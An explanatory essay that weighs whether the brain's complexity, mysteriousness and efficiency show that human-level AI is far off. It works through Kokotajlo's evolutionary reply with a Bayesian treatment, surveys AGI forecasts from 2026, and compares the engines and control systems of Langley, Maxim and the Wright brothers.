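# Do the Brain's Complexity and Efficiency Show That Human-Level AI Is Far Off?

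## The argument from the brain and its terms

Human-level AI, which many writers call AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. People who doubt that it will come soon often point to the human brain. They rely on remarks like one by the neurobiologist Mac Shine, who said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) that neuroscience holds complexity that is "just inaccessible to modern neural networks". Brains release slow-acting chemicals that spread across whole regions and let an animal adjust to a new situation within seconds or minutes, and Shine saw no place for anything like them in an artificial network.

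Shine put no date on human-level AI. Other people take facts of this sort as grounds for a late date, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, wrote out the pattern their reasoning follows. The letter X stands for whichever property of the brain the speaker has in mind:

1. The brain has property X, which seems important to how it works.
2. Nobody knows how to give X to a machine.
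3. Evolution took a long time to give X to brains.
4. So AI of this level is not near.

The last line of Kokotajlo's version concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it matches people at everything. The steps are the same for human-level AI. The argument depends heavily on step 3, because the long evolutionary history makes X look slow to obtain. Step 2 covers only what engineers cannot do today, and they might learn to do it next year. An invented sceptic in Kokotajlo's essay describes that history as "billions of generations of billions of individuals". Kokotajlo set out the argument in order to reject it, reasoning that evolution would have produced a complex, mysterious and efficient brain whether or not a simple machine could do the same work.

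### Brains and artificial neural networks

Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. A neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons on its branching arms. If these signals excite it enough, it sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre, which triggers the release of chemicals onto the next cells. A synapse is the junction between two neurons. Brains learn largely by strengthening some synapses and weakening others.

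A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses vary much more. Quanta Magazine gives 100 trillion, while the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* gives 600 trillion, based on about 7,000 per neuron. *Hostages* (2026) gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as two LED bulbs. Neuron count is a poor guide to ability, since crows solve problems and use tools with only about 2 billion neurons.

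An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it and computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each w is the strength of one connection, b is a constant that shifts the total, and f is a simple function whose graph bends, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Without the bend, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The adjustable numbers, w and b, are the network's parameters, which people often compare to synapses. *Hostages* puts the largest current networks at between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. If one parameter counted as one synapse, which is a loose comparison, the brain would have between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as these networks.

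A training program sets the network's parameters, which start as random values. The network produces an output for an example, and the program scores how far that output is from the right answer. The program then uses backpropagation, a method from calculus, to work back through the layers and find which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. It makes all those changes and moves to the next example. For a language model (the kind of network behind a chatbot), the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than a word. Training the largest networks takes months, megawatts of power, and about ten trillion words or tokens. *Hostages* compares that amount of text with the 100 million to a billion words that a person encounters by adulthood.

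Using a neural network is a separate stage from training it. The network computes a reply to a user's text, and its parameters normally stay unchanged. Brains have no such division, since experience alters synapses while the brain is at work, and the same 20 watts power both learning and doing. Anyone who compares the energy consumption of the two therefore has to say whether the figure for the machine covers its training, its use or both.

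### Complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency

A thing is complex if it has many parts that act on one another. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, also speaking to Quanta Magazine, called the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe". A friend who read a draft of Kokotajlo's essay raised the same point in more detail, as an objection to early dates for human-level AI. A map of neurons and connection strengths might be too coarse to capture what a brain computes. The support cells around the neurons, the processes inside each neuron and the variety of signalling chemicals might all matter, and it is unclear how to include them in an artificial network. Brains also grow some new neurons, and existing tissue can take on new functions after an injury.

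Calling the brain mysterious means that the people who study it do not know how it works. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), most of twelve leading neuroscientists suggested that we may never understand it completely. That becomes an argument about AI only if builders must understand the brain first. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) asserts that AGI does require "a comprehensive understanding of these cognitive processes and their neural bases".

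People who call the brain efficient may mean its use of energy or its use of data. Energy efficiency is useful work per unit of energy. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) attributes the brain's energy efficiency to features "difficult to replicate in silicon", including sparse firing (only a small share of neurons is active at any moment) and short wiring in three dimensions. Data efficiency is skill gained per unit of experience or training data. An engineer can trade some of one for the other. For example, an engineer with few photographs can train a network repeatedly on the same thousand, which saves data but uses more electricity.

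None of these properties implies the others. A supercomputer has billions of transistors and draws megawatts, but its makers have the design of every circuit, so it is complex without being mysterious or energy-efficient. To a scholar in 1500, a lodestone was a plain lump of rock that pulled iron towards it for reasons nobody could explain, so it was mysterious but not complex, and the idea of efficiency did not apply to it. A lever is efficient because it passes on nearly all the work a person puts in, but it is a single rigid bar that a schoolchild can explain. A program that fits a straight line is data-efficient because it needs only two measurements, but it uses just a few lines of algebra.

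The brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood, so an argument can easily slide from one of these properties to another. But they are separate. A full theory of how neurons compute would explain the brain without making it any less complex, and a chip that ran on a tenth of the power would not explain how memory works. Artificial networks are also poorly understood. Engineers can read every parameter of one, yet Quanta Magazine still describes such networks, along with brains, as close to "black boxes".

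### Impossible, far off, or not by present methods

The boldest appeals to the brain conclude that human-level AI is impossible. The commentator Jim Stewartson holds that biological intelligence is analog, working with continuously varying quantities, and that converting these into bits destroys what matters about them: "You will never get a truly intelligent digital computer". He is more hopeful about analog machines. If he were right about digital ones, the time evolution took would be irrelevant. But the brain's being analog does not show that digital computers can't be intelligent. Neurons are noisy, and the brain's intelligence can hardly depend on differences smaller than the noise, so a digital machine with fine enough steps need not lose anything the brain could have used.

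Some remarks that seem to rule out human-level AI are about something narrower, such as energy use. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no way" a neural network could ever operate on just 20 watts. He could be right even if a machine that drew a megawatt matched people at every intellectual task.

Working scientists more often conclude that present methods will fall short. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, drew on a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. They write that current AI copes badly with the physical world, does not go on learning as animals do, and wastes energy and data. They judge these gaps "unlikely to close through scaling alone", that is, through larger networks and training runs.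 *Creating Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that evolution optimised biological intelligence for "exactly the traits current AI lacks", and recommends networks whose units send brief pulses, as neurons do. The forum commenter Endmaker cites a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

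All this is evidence for a late date only if the missing methods will be slow to find. If researchers found them in 2027, the 76% could have been right and human-level AI could still arrive before 2030. Zador and colleagues do not claim that the methods will be slow to find. They say their alternatives will be needed whether the present approach levels off in three years or in fifteen, and they describe their programme as a complement to what industry is doing. One of the gaps they identify also matters less if human-level AI means AI that can do intellectual work, since a system that cannot clear a dinner table might still be able to run a laboratory's calculations or draft its papers.

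Unlike both of these, the conclusion in Kokotajlo's pattern is that human-level AI is possible by some method but a long way off. The facts about the brain do not lead to this conclusion on their own, since some writers accept them and expect the opposite. *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), by a psychiatrist and a physics student, describes the brain's 86 billion neurons, several hundred trillion synapses and 20-watt power use, and how little anyone knows about the way it produces thought. It then predicts that AI will surpass the brain, because builders can keep adding hardware, data and energy, while the skull limits the brain's size.

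### What "near" means in late 2026

A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually expressed as a probability spread over years. Some timelines have shortened during 2026. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said earlier in the year that AGI was three to five years away. In October his estimate was two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, which points to 2028 or 2029. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, which very few people would pass, is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

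Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026, he reaffirmed an earlier forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

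After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg disagreed, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). In his view, Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

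Hassabis and Legg help run a company that builds these systems, and Kanchwala rightly adds that agreement on a number does not prove it correct. Forecasts from outside the large laboratories vary more but include the same years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year if nothing slows development. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on the podcast that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives 2040 as the median date for full automation, the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. But Erdil also sees about a 20% chance of a runaway acceleration that yields AI more competent than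 any human expert before 2029.

In late 2026, "near" means within about five years, and 2040 counts as a cautious forecast. Someone who says the brain shows that human-level AI is far off, meaning decades away, disagrees with Erdil as well as Hassabis.

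## Why evolution would produce such a brain either way

Engineers and natural selection work under different limits. A company can fill a warehouse with machinery, power it from the grid and replace the parts that break. An animal has to carry its brain around and find the food to run it every day. Kokotajlo's reply to the argument from the brain, which he wrote in 2021, depends on this difference. It has three steps:

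1. Evolution typically produces designs that are complex, mysterious and efficient, even where a simple and wasteful design would work almost as well, or better, for human purposes.
2. Suppose, then, that transformative AI needed only a plain neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. The human brain would still look the way it does.
3. So the way the brain looks is almost no evidence about how hard transformative AI is to build.

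Step 2 holds only if natural selection would have passed over the plain network even though it worked. Kokotajlo gives five reasons to think so, which he says readers can skip if the point already seems obvious. He offers little evidence for them, and some are much stronger than others.

### Why evolved things are hard to understand

The most general of the five is that living things usually baffle the people who study them, even when a simple machine can do a similar job. People were still confused about basic facts of bird flight when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane. Natural selection keeps whatever works and doesn't favour parts that a biologist could easily separate and label. Artificial neural networks are also hard to interpret, although the procedure that trains them fits on a page. A brain could likewise be hard to understand even if the instructions for growing one were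 short.

Complexity is different, because evolution may favour short recipes, as Jacob Cannell argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). The genome holds limited information, and much of it describes other organs and the basic chemistry of cells. Short recipes are also exponentially easier to find by chance. A design that takes ten more yes-or-no choices to specify than another is 1,024 times less likely to turn up. Natural selection does far better than blind chance because it builds on partial successes, but short recipes should keep some of their advantage.

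Cannell concludes that the brain is mostly a general learning system that gets its detailed skills from experience rather than genes. Part of his evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes into a region of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) that normally handles sound. The region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex and began to function like it, though less well.

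Neuroscientists have not settled the question. Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos sent their *Survey on cortical uniformity* to 135 of them, and only six replied. They leaned towards Cannell's view that differences between areas of cortex come from learning. But all six seemed to think a good account of one area would leave much of the rest of the cortex unexplained.

If Cannell is right, evolution does not reliably make brains complex, and Kokotajlo's step 1 is too strong. But this would weaken the sceptic's argument more, which depends on the brain being complex.

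### What a larger brain would cost

Kokotajlo has better support for his claim that a brain ten times larger would be a disaster for its owner. It would use ten times the energy, restrict movement and make birth harder. Natural selection would instead favour instincts, specialised parts and other ways of getting the same ability from a smaller brain.

An adult human brain weighs about 1,350 grams and uses 20 watts, or about 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. That is 20–25% of the energy a resting body uses, compared with 3–4% in most mammals. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the share at about 87% in newborns. Extra connections would probably raise energy use in proportion, since *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* reports about the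 same glucose use per synapse for monkeys and humans. On these figures, an adult brain ten times larger would weigh 13.5 kilograms and need 4,000 kilocalories a day. An adult's resting energy needs would roughly triple, and a newborn's would be almost nine times as high.

Biologists have tested the trade-off on a small scale. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) describe breeding some guppies for large brains and others for small ones. Scientific American reports that the first group's brains ended up about 9% larger. The researchers then trained females to find food near a card with a particular number of symbols, either two or four, and the large-brained females learned better. But their guts were 8% smaller (20% in males), and the large-brained fish produced 19% fewer offspring.

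Healy and Rowe suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so never had the chance to connect the symbols with food. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish had no other food and ate every day. The result looks sound for guppies, but the anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending it to other species. Her caution seems right, since mammals may make different trade-offs for larger brains than guppies do. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* recounts that Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species of mammal and found that larger brains tended to go with smaller stores of fat, but not with smaller guts.

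The guppies are still a small example of what Kokotajlo describes. Larger brains made the females more capable, but in the wild the loss of offspring could have stopped such brains from spreading. A company that builds a larger network faces no comparable penalty. The extra 3,600 kilocalories a day that would ruin a person are about four kilowatt-hours, which cost less than two dollars in most countries. Builders can buy the electricity a computer needs, even if it needs far more than a brain does for the same work.

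### Childhood, trial and error, and instinct

Builders can also train a network for longer. An animal can get more training only through a longer childhood, and Kokotajlo points out that a childhood ten times as long would leave far more time for predators and accidents. He gives no figures, but if children had a 2% chance of dying each year, 74% would survive a childhood of 15 years and only 5% would survive one of 150. Instincts that reduced how much an animal had to learn could therefore be worth a good deal of added complexity.

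Humans evolved an unusually long childhood, so this limit is somewhat flexible. But the value of learning may not fully explain that long childhood. *A model for brain life history evolution* reproduces the slow growth of children's bodies from the energy a child needs to grow a body and a brain while also maintaining the brain it already has.

Kokotajlo next argues that evolution gets clever improvements "for free". Millions of animals live and die in every generation anyway, and each one is a trial of a slightly different design. An engineer who wanted to try a million designs would have to pay for them all, and so has more reason to settle for a plain one that works. Cannell notes, though, that organisms spend energy copying every extra piece of genetic code when their cells divide, so complexity that does nothing for the animal should tend to disappear. But Kokotajlo needs only the weaker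 claim that intricate parts build up where they help.

His remaining reason is the most speculative. An animal with a highly capable brain but no inborn preferences would leave few descendants, because nothing would direct it towards food, safety or mates. So perhaps most of the brain's complexity aligns behaviour with reproduction and adds nothing to ability. Some of it surely has this purpose. Babies, for instance, are born with simple taste preferences, which experience refines until many adults enjoy coffee.

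"Most" is harder to defend. One reader of Cannell's article objected that damage to particular brain regions can remove particular abilities, such as recognising faces. *Modularity is the Bedrock of* (2026) argues more generally that specialised parts help a system solve problems. On this view, no problem solver is universal, because the built-in assumptions that speed up learning on one kind of problem don't suit another. If so, a good part of the brain's complexity contributes to ability, and builders may want to copy some of it. Kokotajlo can accept this and keep his conclusion, because a small brain that has to learn quickly would benefit from specialised parts even if a much larger and slower learner could manage without them.

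### How far a complex brain should move a forecast

Kokotajlo's phrase "almost zero evidence" has a precise meaning in probability theory. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Here the observation is that the human brain is complex, and the rival hypotheses are that human-level AI is near and that it is far off:

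likelihood ratio = P(complex brain | near) ÷ P(complex brain | far)

The vertical bar means "if". A ratio of one means the observation is no evidence, and a ratio below one favours "far". Multiplying the odds of "near" by the ratio updates the forecast.

Suppose that a forecaster, before considering the brain, gives a 40% probability that human-level AI is near and a 60% probability that it is far off. Suppose also that a complex brain is 95% likely if AI is near and 99% likely if it is far off, a likelihood ratio of 0.96. These numbers are invented, but they fit Kokotajlo's view. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AI is near in 400, of which 380 contain complex brains, and far off in 600, of which 594 contain complex brains. Once the forecaster learns that the brain is complex, 974 worlds remain. AI is near in 380 of them, or 39%, so the forecast falls by one percentage point.

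With other numbers, the brain's complexity would matter much more. If a complex brain were 50% likely when AI is near and certain when it is far off, the probability that AI is near would fall from 40% to 25%. So the dispute is about how often evolution would have produced a complex brain in a world where AI is easy to build.

The answer depends on why AI is easy in that world. Kokotajlo imagines a plain network that has to be ten times the size of a brain, and natural selection would have eliminated that even if it had arisen. But AI might instead be easy because a plain design works at the size of a brain. There would have been no reason for natural selection to eliminate such a design, and if designs with short recipes evolve more easily, it might well have evolved. Suppose such a design exists in half of the worlds where AI is near, and it evolves in 40% of those. A complex brain is then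 80% likely if AI is near, and the forecast falls to 35%.

| Chance of a complex brain if AI is near | Chance of a complex brain if AI is far off | A forecast of 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 39% |
| 80% | 99% | 35% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |

Each further example of the brain's intricacy should move a forecast less than the one before, because the examples are not independent. A forecaster who knows that natural selection has made the brain's cells intricate will not be surprised to find that its chemistry and wiring are intricate too. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.96, would lower a forecast of 40% to about 31%, but a sceptic's list of ten related examples should lower it by less.

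### If a simple brain would have been good news

A strong objection to Kokotajlo starts from the idea that people would have expected AI sooner if the brain had turned out to be simple. Some writers who believe it is fairly simple do expect AI sooner for that reason. Cannell's view of the brain led him to write in 2015 that AGI "could be surprisingly close". Alex Zhu, in *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020), listed the uniformity of the cortex among the variables that affected his timeline. He also suspected that experts disagree about dates partly because they disagree about how closely artificial networks resemble human intuition. He placed Shane Legg and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at opposite ends of this disagreement. Legg thought early on that networks might reproduce what the cortex does, and had predicted since 2009 that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s. Brooks denied that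 such networks were capable of real perception and expected AGI to take more than a century.

If a simple brain is a reason to expect AI sooner, a complex brain has to be a reason to expect it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the rule behind this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis H and an observation E that may or may not occur,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

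A person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible observation, weighted by the probability of that observation. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. In those trials, both fear and calm in prison counted as proof of an accused woman's guilt.

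The objection is correct, and it rules out the claim that the brain's complexity is no evidence whatever. But the same rule also limits how much the complexity can count. In the example of 1,000 worlds, 26 contain simple brains, and AI is near in 20 of those. A forecaster who discovered a simple brain should therefore jump from 40% to 77%. That large jump had only a 2.6% chance of happening, so a very small drop in the other 97.4% of cases is enough to balance it:

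0.974 × 39.0% + 0.026 × 76.9% = 40%

We would have learned a lot from finding a simple brain because it was so unlikely. Nearly everybody should have expected a complex one, whatever they thought about AI. Someone who thinks a simple brain was a real possibility should adjust their view more, as in the lower rows of the table. But they need a reason to believe that evolution would have found and used a simple design. The disadvantages of large brains make that less likely for any design that needs many neurons.

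Kokotajlo supposes that an oversized plain network would work and asks what the brain would look like in that case. It would look much the same if no such network could work, so his argument does not show that a simple design for human-level AI exists. A forecaster who began at 40%, or at 5% for other reasons, should stay close to that number. The argument removes one reason to expect a delay, but a positive case for an early date needs other evidence. Kokotajlo bases his own case on the history of flight, which he considers weak evidence.

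### Necessity and delay

Appeals to the brain can still work if they do more than point to an impressive property. Kokotajlo says that they have to establish two things about the property X:

- **Necessity:** AI could not reach the level in question without X.
- **Delay:** engineers would not obtain X soon after computing power becomes plentiful.

An argument of this kind can fail because AI may not need X, as sleep shows. Brains need sleep, it has a long evolutionary history, and scientists still argue about what it does, so a sceptic could substitute it for X in the original pattern. Yet chatbots write and calculate without sleeping, and nobody thinks we must understand sleep before we can build human-level AI.

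Whether X is necessary also depends on the level of AI. Kokotajlo notes that powerful tools for research and development might be enough for transformative AI, as might a system that was worse than people in some respects and vastly better in others. Neither would need every property that human-level AI requires.

Fluent language shows that a property can be necessary for human-level AI without delaying it for long. A machine that could not hold a conversation or write a report would not count as human-level AI. In 2010 nobody knew how to build a machine that used ordinary language fluently, and evolution had taken a very long time to produce animals that could. By 2023 chatbots could do it, largely because engineers had trained much bigger networks on much more text.

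Kokotajlo gives three reasons why engineers might obtain a missing property quickly. They can use computers to search through designs, as evolution did but more efficiently. They can think about the problem and borrow ideas from biology. They can also make networks larger and train them for longer, which makes a working design easier to find because more designs work when size and training are plentiful. He does not claim that enlarging a bad design will make it work. A sceptic who argues that the missing property will cause a delay has to explain why all three approaches would fail to produce it, even with networks much larger than the brain.

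Both conditions have to hold for the same property, so a list of some necessary properties and some slow ones proves nothing if no property is both. But a sceptic who lists twenty properties needs only one that meets both conditions. Kokotajlo thought sceptics could build a good argument of this kind around data efficiency, though it did not persuade him.

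## Birds and aircraft

Kokotajlo invents two characters who argue about flying machines in the late 1800s and about AI now. Shorty thinks the new machine is close, and Longs thinks it is a long way off. In the 1800s, Shorty reasons that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people should be able to build winged machines that do the same. Shorty expects the remaining details to take only a few years once a motor gives as much power for its weight as bird muscle. In the argument about AI, Shorty replaces the motor with the human-lifetime milestone, the point at which engineers can train a network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime.

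Longs gives much the same list of objections both times:

| About flying machines | About AI |
|---|---|
| Birds flap, but machines have propellers and fixed wings | Brains probably do not learn by backpropagation |
| Flight may depend on air seeping between feathers, not just on bones, muscles and wing surfaces | Thought may depend on support cells and chemistry, not just on neurons and their connections |
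| Birds regrow feathers and heal | Brains grow new neurons and adapt after damage |
| Birds soar long distances without flapping, and nobody knows how | Brains learn from little data, and nobody knows why |

Longs adds that nobody knows how birds steer through the air without crashing. Kokotajlo gives this objection no counterpart in the argument about AI.

Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, which some well-known people had said was impossible. It had propellers and fixed wings, it could not heal, and its builders did not need to know how air flows between feathers. The pilot did have to balance and steer it. The Wrights therefore succeeded without most of what was on Longs's list, and the exception, balancing and steering, was the item with no counterpart in AI.

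### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo began writing with only a hunch that powered flight became possible once engines had a high enough power-to-weight ratio. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then searched for the power and weight of other engines, mostly from before 1910, and they plotted the ratios by date. The ratio rose over time, and the first powered flight came at around the time engines matched birds. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade it was invented.

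Kokotajlo admits several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that about half of that weight is not engine, which would make the true power-to-weight ratios twice as high. The figure for birds comes from a single species. He thinks the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful, and the Wrights' later engines suggest he is right. According to *1906-1912 Wright 4-40 Engine*, the model they built in those years gave 28 to 40 horsepower and weighed 160 pounds, so its power-to-weight ratio was at least two and a half times that of their 1903 engine. When engines improve that fast, a twofold error moves the date at which they overtake birds by only a few years.

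A more serious weakness is that the graph includes only one invention. Many things improved steadily during the 19th century, and each had reached some level by 1903. Individual machines are a better test, because some had strong engines and still failed.

### Maxim and Langley

Hiram Maxim, who had made a fortune from the machine gun, built a flying machine in the 1890s. Hobbs records in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that it ran on a twin-cylinder steam plant and reached the stage of flight tests. It weighed about 8,000 pounds and had about 360 horsepower, or 22 pounds for each horsepower. The Wrights' aeroplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, or about 62 pounds for each horsepower. On a test run in Kent in July 1894, Maxim's machine rose off its track and broke through a restraining guard rail, and Maxim shut off the steam. So an engine had lifted a crewed machine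 off the ground nine years before the Wrights flew. But nobody had shown that a pilot could balance the machine in free air, and Maxim never flew it.

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, started with small models and worked toward larger aircraft. By 1894 his team had a steam plant that produced 1.1 horsepower and weighed 6.4 pounds, according to *The “Air-Runners”*. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*, one of his unmanned steam models flew three-quarters of a mile in 1896, and Congress gave him $51,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person.

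The engine for this larger aircraft, also called the Aerodrome, began as an unreliable eight-horsepower design by Stephen Balzer. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, rebuilt it, and by September 1900 he had an experimental version that weighed 108 pounds and gave 18.5 horsepower. It ran for only three or four minutes, with wet cloths to cool it, according to AviationPros' *Past Contact! Mechanics in Aviation History*. In a March 1903 letter quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*, Manly reported 52 horsepower from a 120-pound engine. The finished engine could run for up to ten hours, and no engine in the world had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture.

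The Wrights' engine produced much less power for its weight. Charles Taylor, the mechanic who made it in six weeks with a lathe and a drill press, recalled that it weighed 180 pounds and produced 12 horsepower. *1903 Engine*, which quotes him, adds that it could produce nearly 16.

| Engine | Horsepower | Pounds | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langley's model steam plant, 1894 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 280 |
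| Manly's experimental engine, 1900 | 18.5 | 108 | 5.8 | 280 |
| Manly's engine for the Aerodrome, 1903 | 52 | 120 | 2.3 | 710 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 12 | 180 | 15 | 110 |
| The Wrights' engine at its peak, 1903 | 16 | 180 | 11 | 150 |

Langley therefore had about six and a half times as much power per kilogram of engine as the Wrights, or about five times as much at their engine's peak. The weight Manly gave was for what he called "the engine proper", so including cooling water and other equipment would narrow the gap, but it could not have closed it. The extra equipment would have had to weigh 660 pounds to raise Manly's engine to the Wrights' 15 pounds per horsepower, and the whole Aerodrome weighed only about 850 pounds.

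The Aerodrome failed anyway. On 7 October 1903 Manly tried to take off from a houseboat on the Potomac River, but the aircraft apparently caught on its catapult and fell into the water. A second attempt failed on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which draws on information from the US National Air and Space Museum, calls the engine excellent and attributes the failure to Langley's decision to enlarge his models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized aircraft. If a builder doubles every dimension of a model, the wings have four times the area but must carry eight times the weight.

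Glenn Curtiss, a rival fighting the Wrights over patents, rebuilt the Aerodrome with floats in 1914 to show that it could have flown. By then its engine produced only 35 horsepower, and the aircraft stayed up for no more than five seconds at a time. With an 80-horsepower engine it flew further, but none of its pilots could turn it by more than a few degrees. The Wrights' second aeroplane, with 18 horsepower, had flown four full circles in 1904. Curtiss had changed the Aerodrome and made it heavier, so his trials do not show how it would have flown in 1903, but they suggest that more power did not fix its poor steering.

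### How the Wrights solved the problem

The Wrights thought control was the basic problem of flight and the engine could wait, as Hobbs explains. They began with gliders, which use gravity as a free and reliable source of power. From watching buzzards, Wilbur believed that birds recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers built wings that a pilot could twist with cables to roll the aircraft, and added a rudder at the back and a movable surface in front to raise or lower the nose. When their gliders produced less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a small wind tunnel and tested model wings themselves. By the end of 1902, about three years after Wilbur's first experiment with a kite, they had a glider they could control in all three directions.

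The Wrights did not start on the engine until shortly before Christmas 1902. Wilbur had not expected it to be a great obstacle. In September 1901 he told a society of engineers that people already knew how to build engines light and powerful enough, and that several builders had made working motors weighing no more than nine pounds per horsepower. The engine that flew in 1903 weighed more than that per horsepower.

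Hobbs treats the engine as a harder problem than Wilbur did. He writes that it had to perform better than any standard of the time, and that the brothers wrote to a fairly large number of manufacturers before making it themselves, so they could not just buy what they needed. But their target was only eight horsepower, and a good mechanic reached it easily. Engines had stopped being the main obstacle by about 1901, and perhaps earlier.

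Engines had certainly been an obstacle in the 1880s. The first petrol engines for vehicles weighed well over 100 pounds per horsepower, so a 12-horsepower engine would have added more than half a ton to an aeroplane that weighed about a third of a ton. This supports Kokotajlo's claim about decades, as do events after 1903. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906 with about four times the Wrights' horsepower and a much less controllable aircraft. French experimenters had heard about the Wrights' gliders by then, so this was not a fully independent invention, but his flight makes it hard to believe that the world would have waited until 1930 for an aeroplane without the Wrights.

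However, a claim about decades is too imprecise to settle the dispute over AI. Langley's steam plant of 1894 already produced more power for its weight than the engine that flew in 1903. If engines were ready in 1894, the "few years" that Shorty allowed for details turned out to be nine. A nine-year delay would move a forecast of human-level AI from 2029 to 2038, which is most of the gap between the people who now call it near and those who are more cautious.

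### What power can replace

An aircraft with a poor wing can still fly if it has enough power. Life Itself's *Planes II*, a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, shows why. To stay level at a steady speed, an aircraft needs a forward push equal to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, which is how many times greater the upward force on it is than the resistance of the air. Power is force multiplied by speed, so

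P = m × g × v ÷ (L/D)

Here m is the mass of the aircraft, g is the strength of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), v is the speed and L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. For an aircraft roughly like the Wrights', with a mass of 340 kilograms, a speed of 13 metres per second and a lift-to-drag ratio of 7, the formula gives about 6,200 watts, or just over eight horsepower. The Wrights' 12 horsepower was enough for this and for the losses in the chains and propellers. If the lift-to-drag ratio had been half as large, the aircraft would have needed nearly 17 horsepower. The Wrights' engine could not have supplied that, but Langley's could have supplied much more.

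A good enough design can also make up for having very little power. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscles at their best produce about a tenth as much power for their weight as bird muscles, and nobody took off under human power alone until 1961. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. Its designer, Paul MacCready, had reduced everything in the formula that increases the power needed. The aircraft weighed about 32 kilograms without its pilot, flew slowly and had very long wings, which cut the drag that comes from producing lift. Flight therefore does not strictly require a strong engine, but people with the materials and knowledge of 1903 needed one. Langley's failures show that a strong engine was not sufficient.

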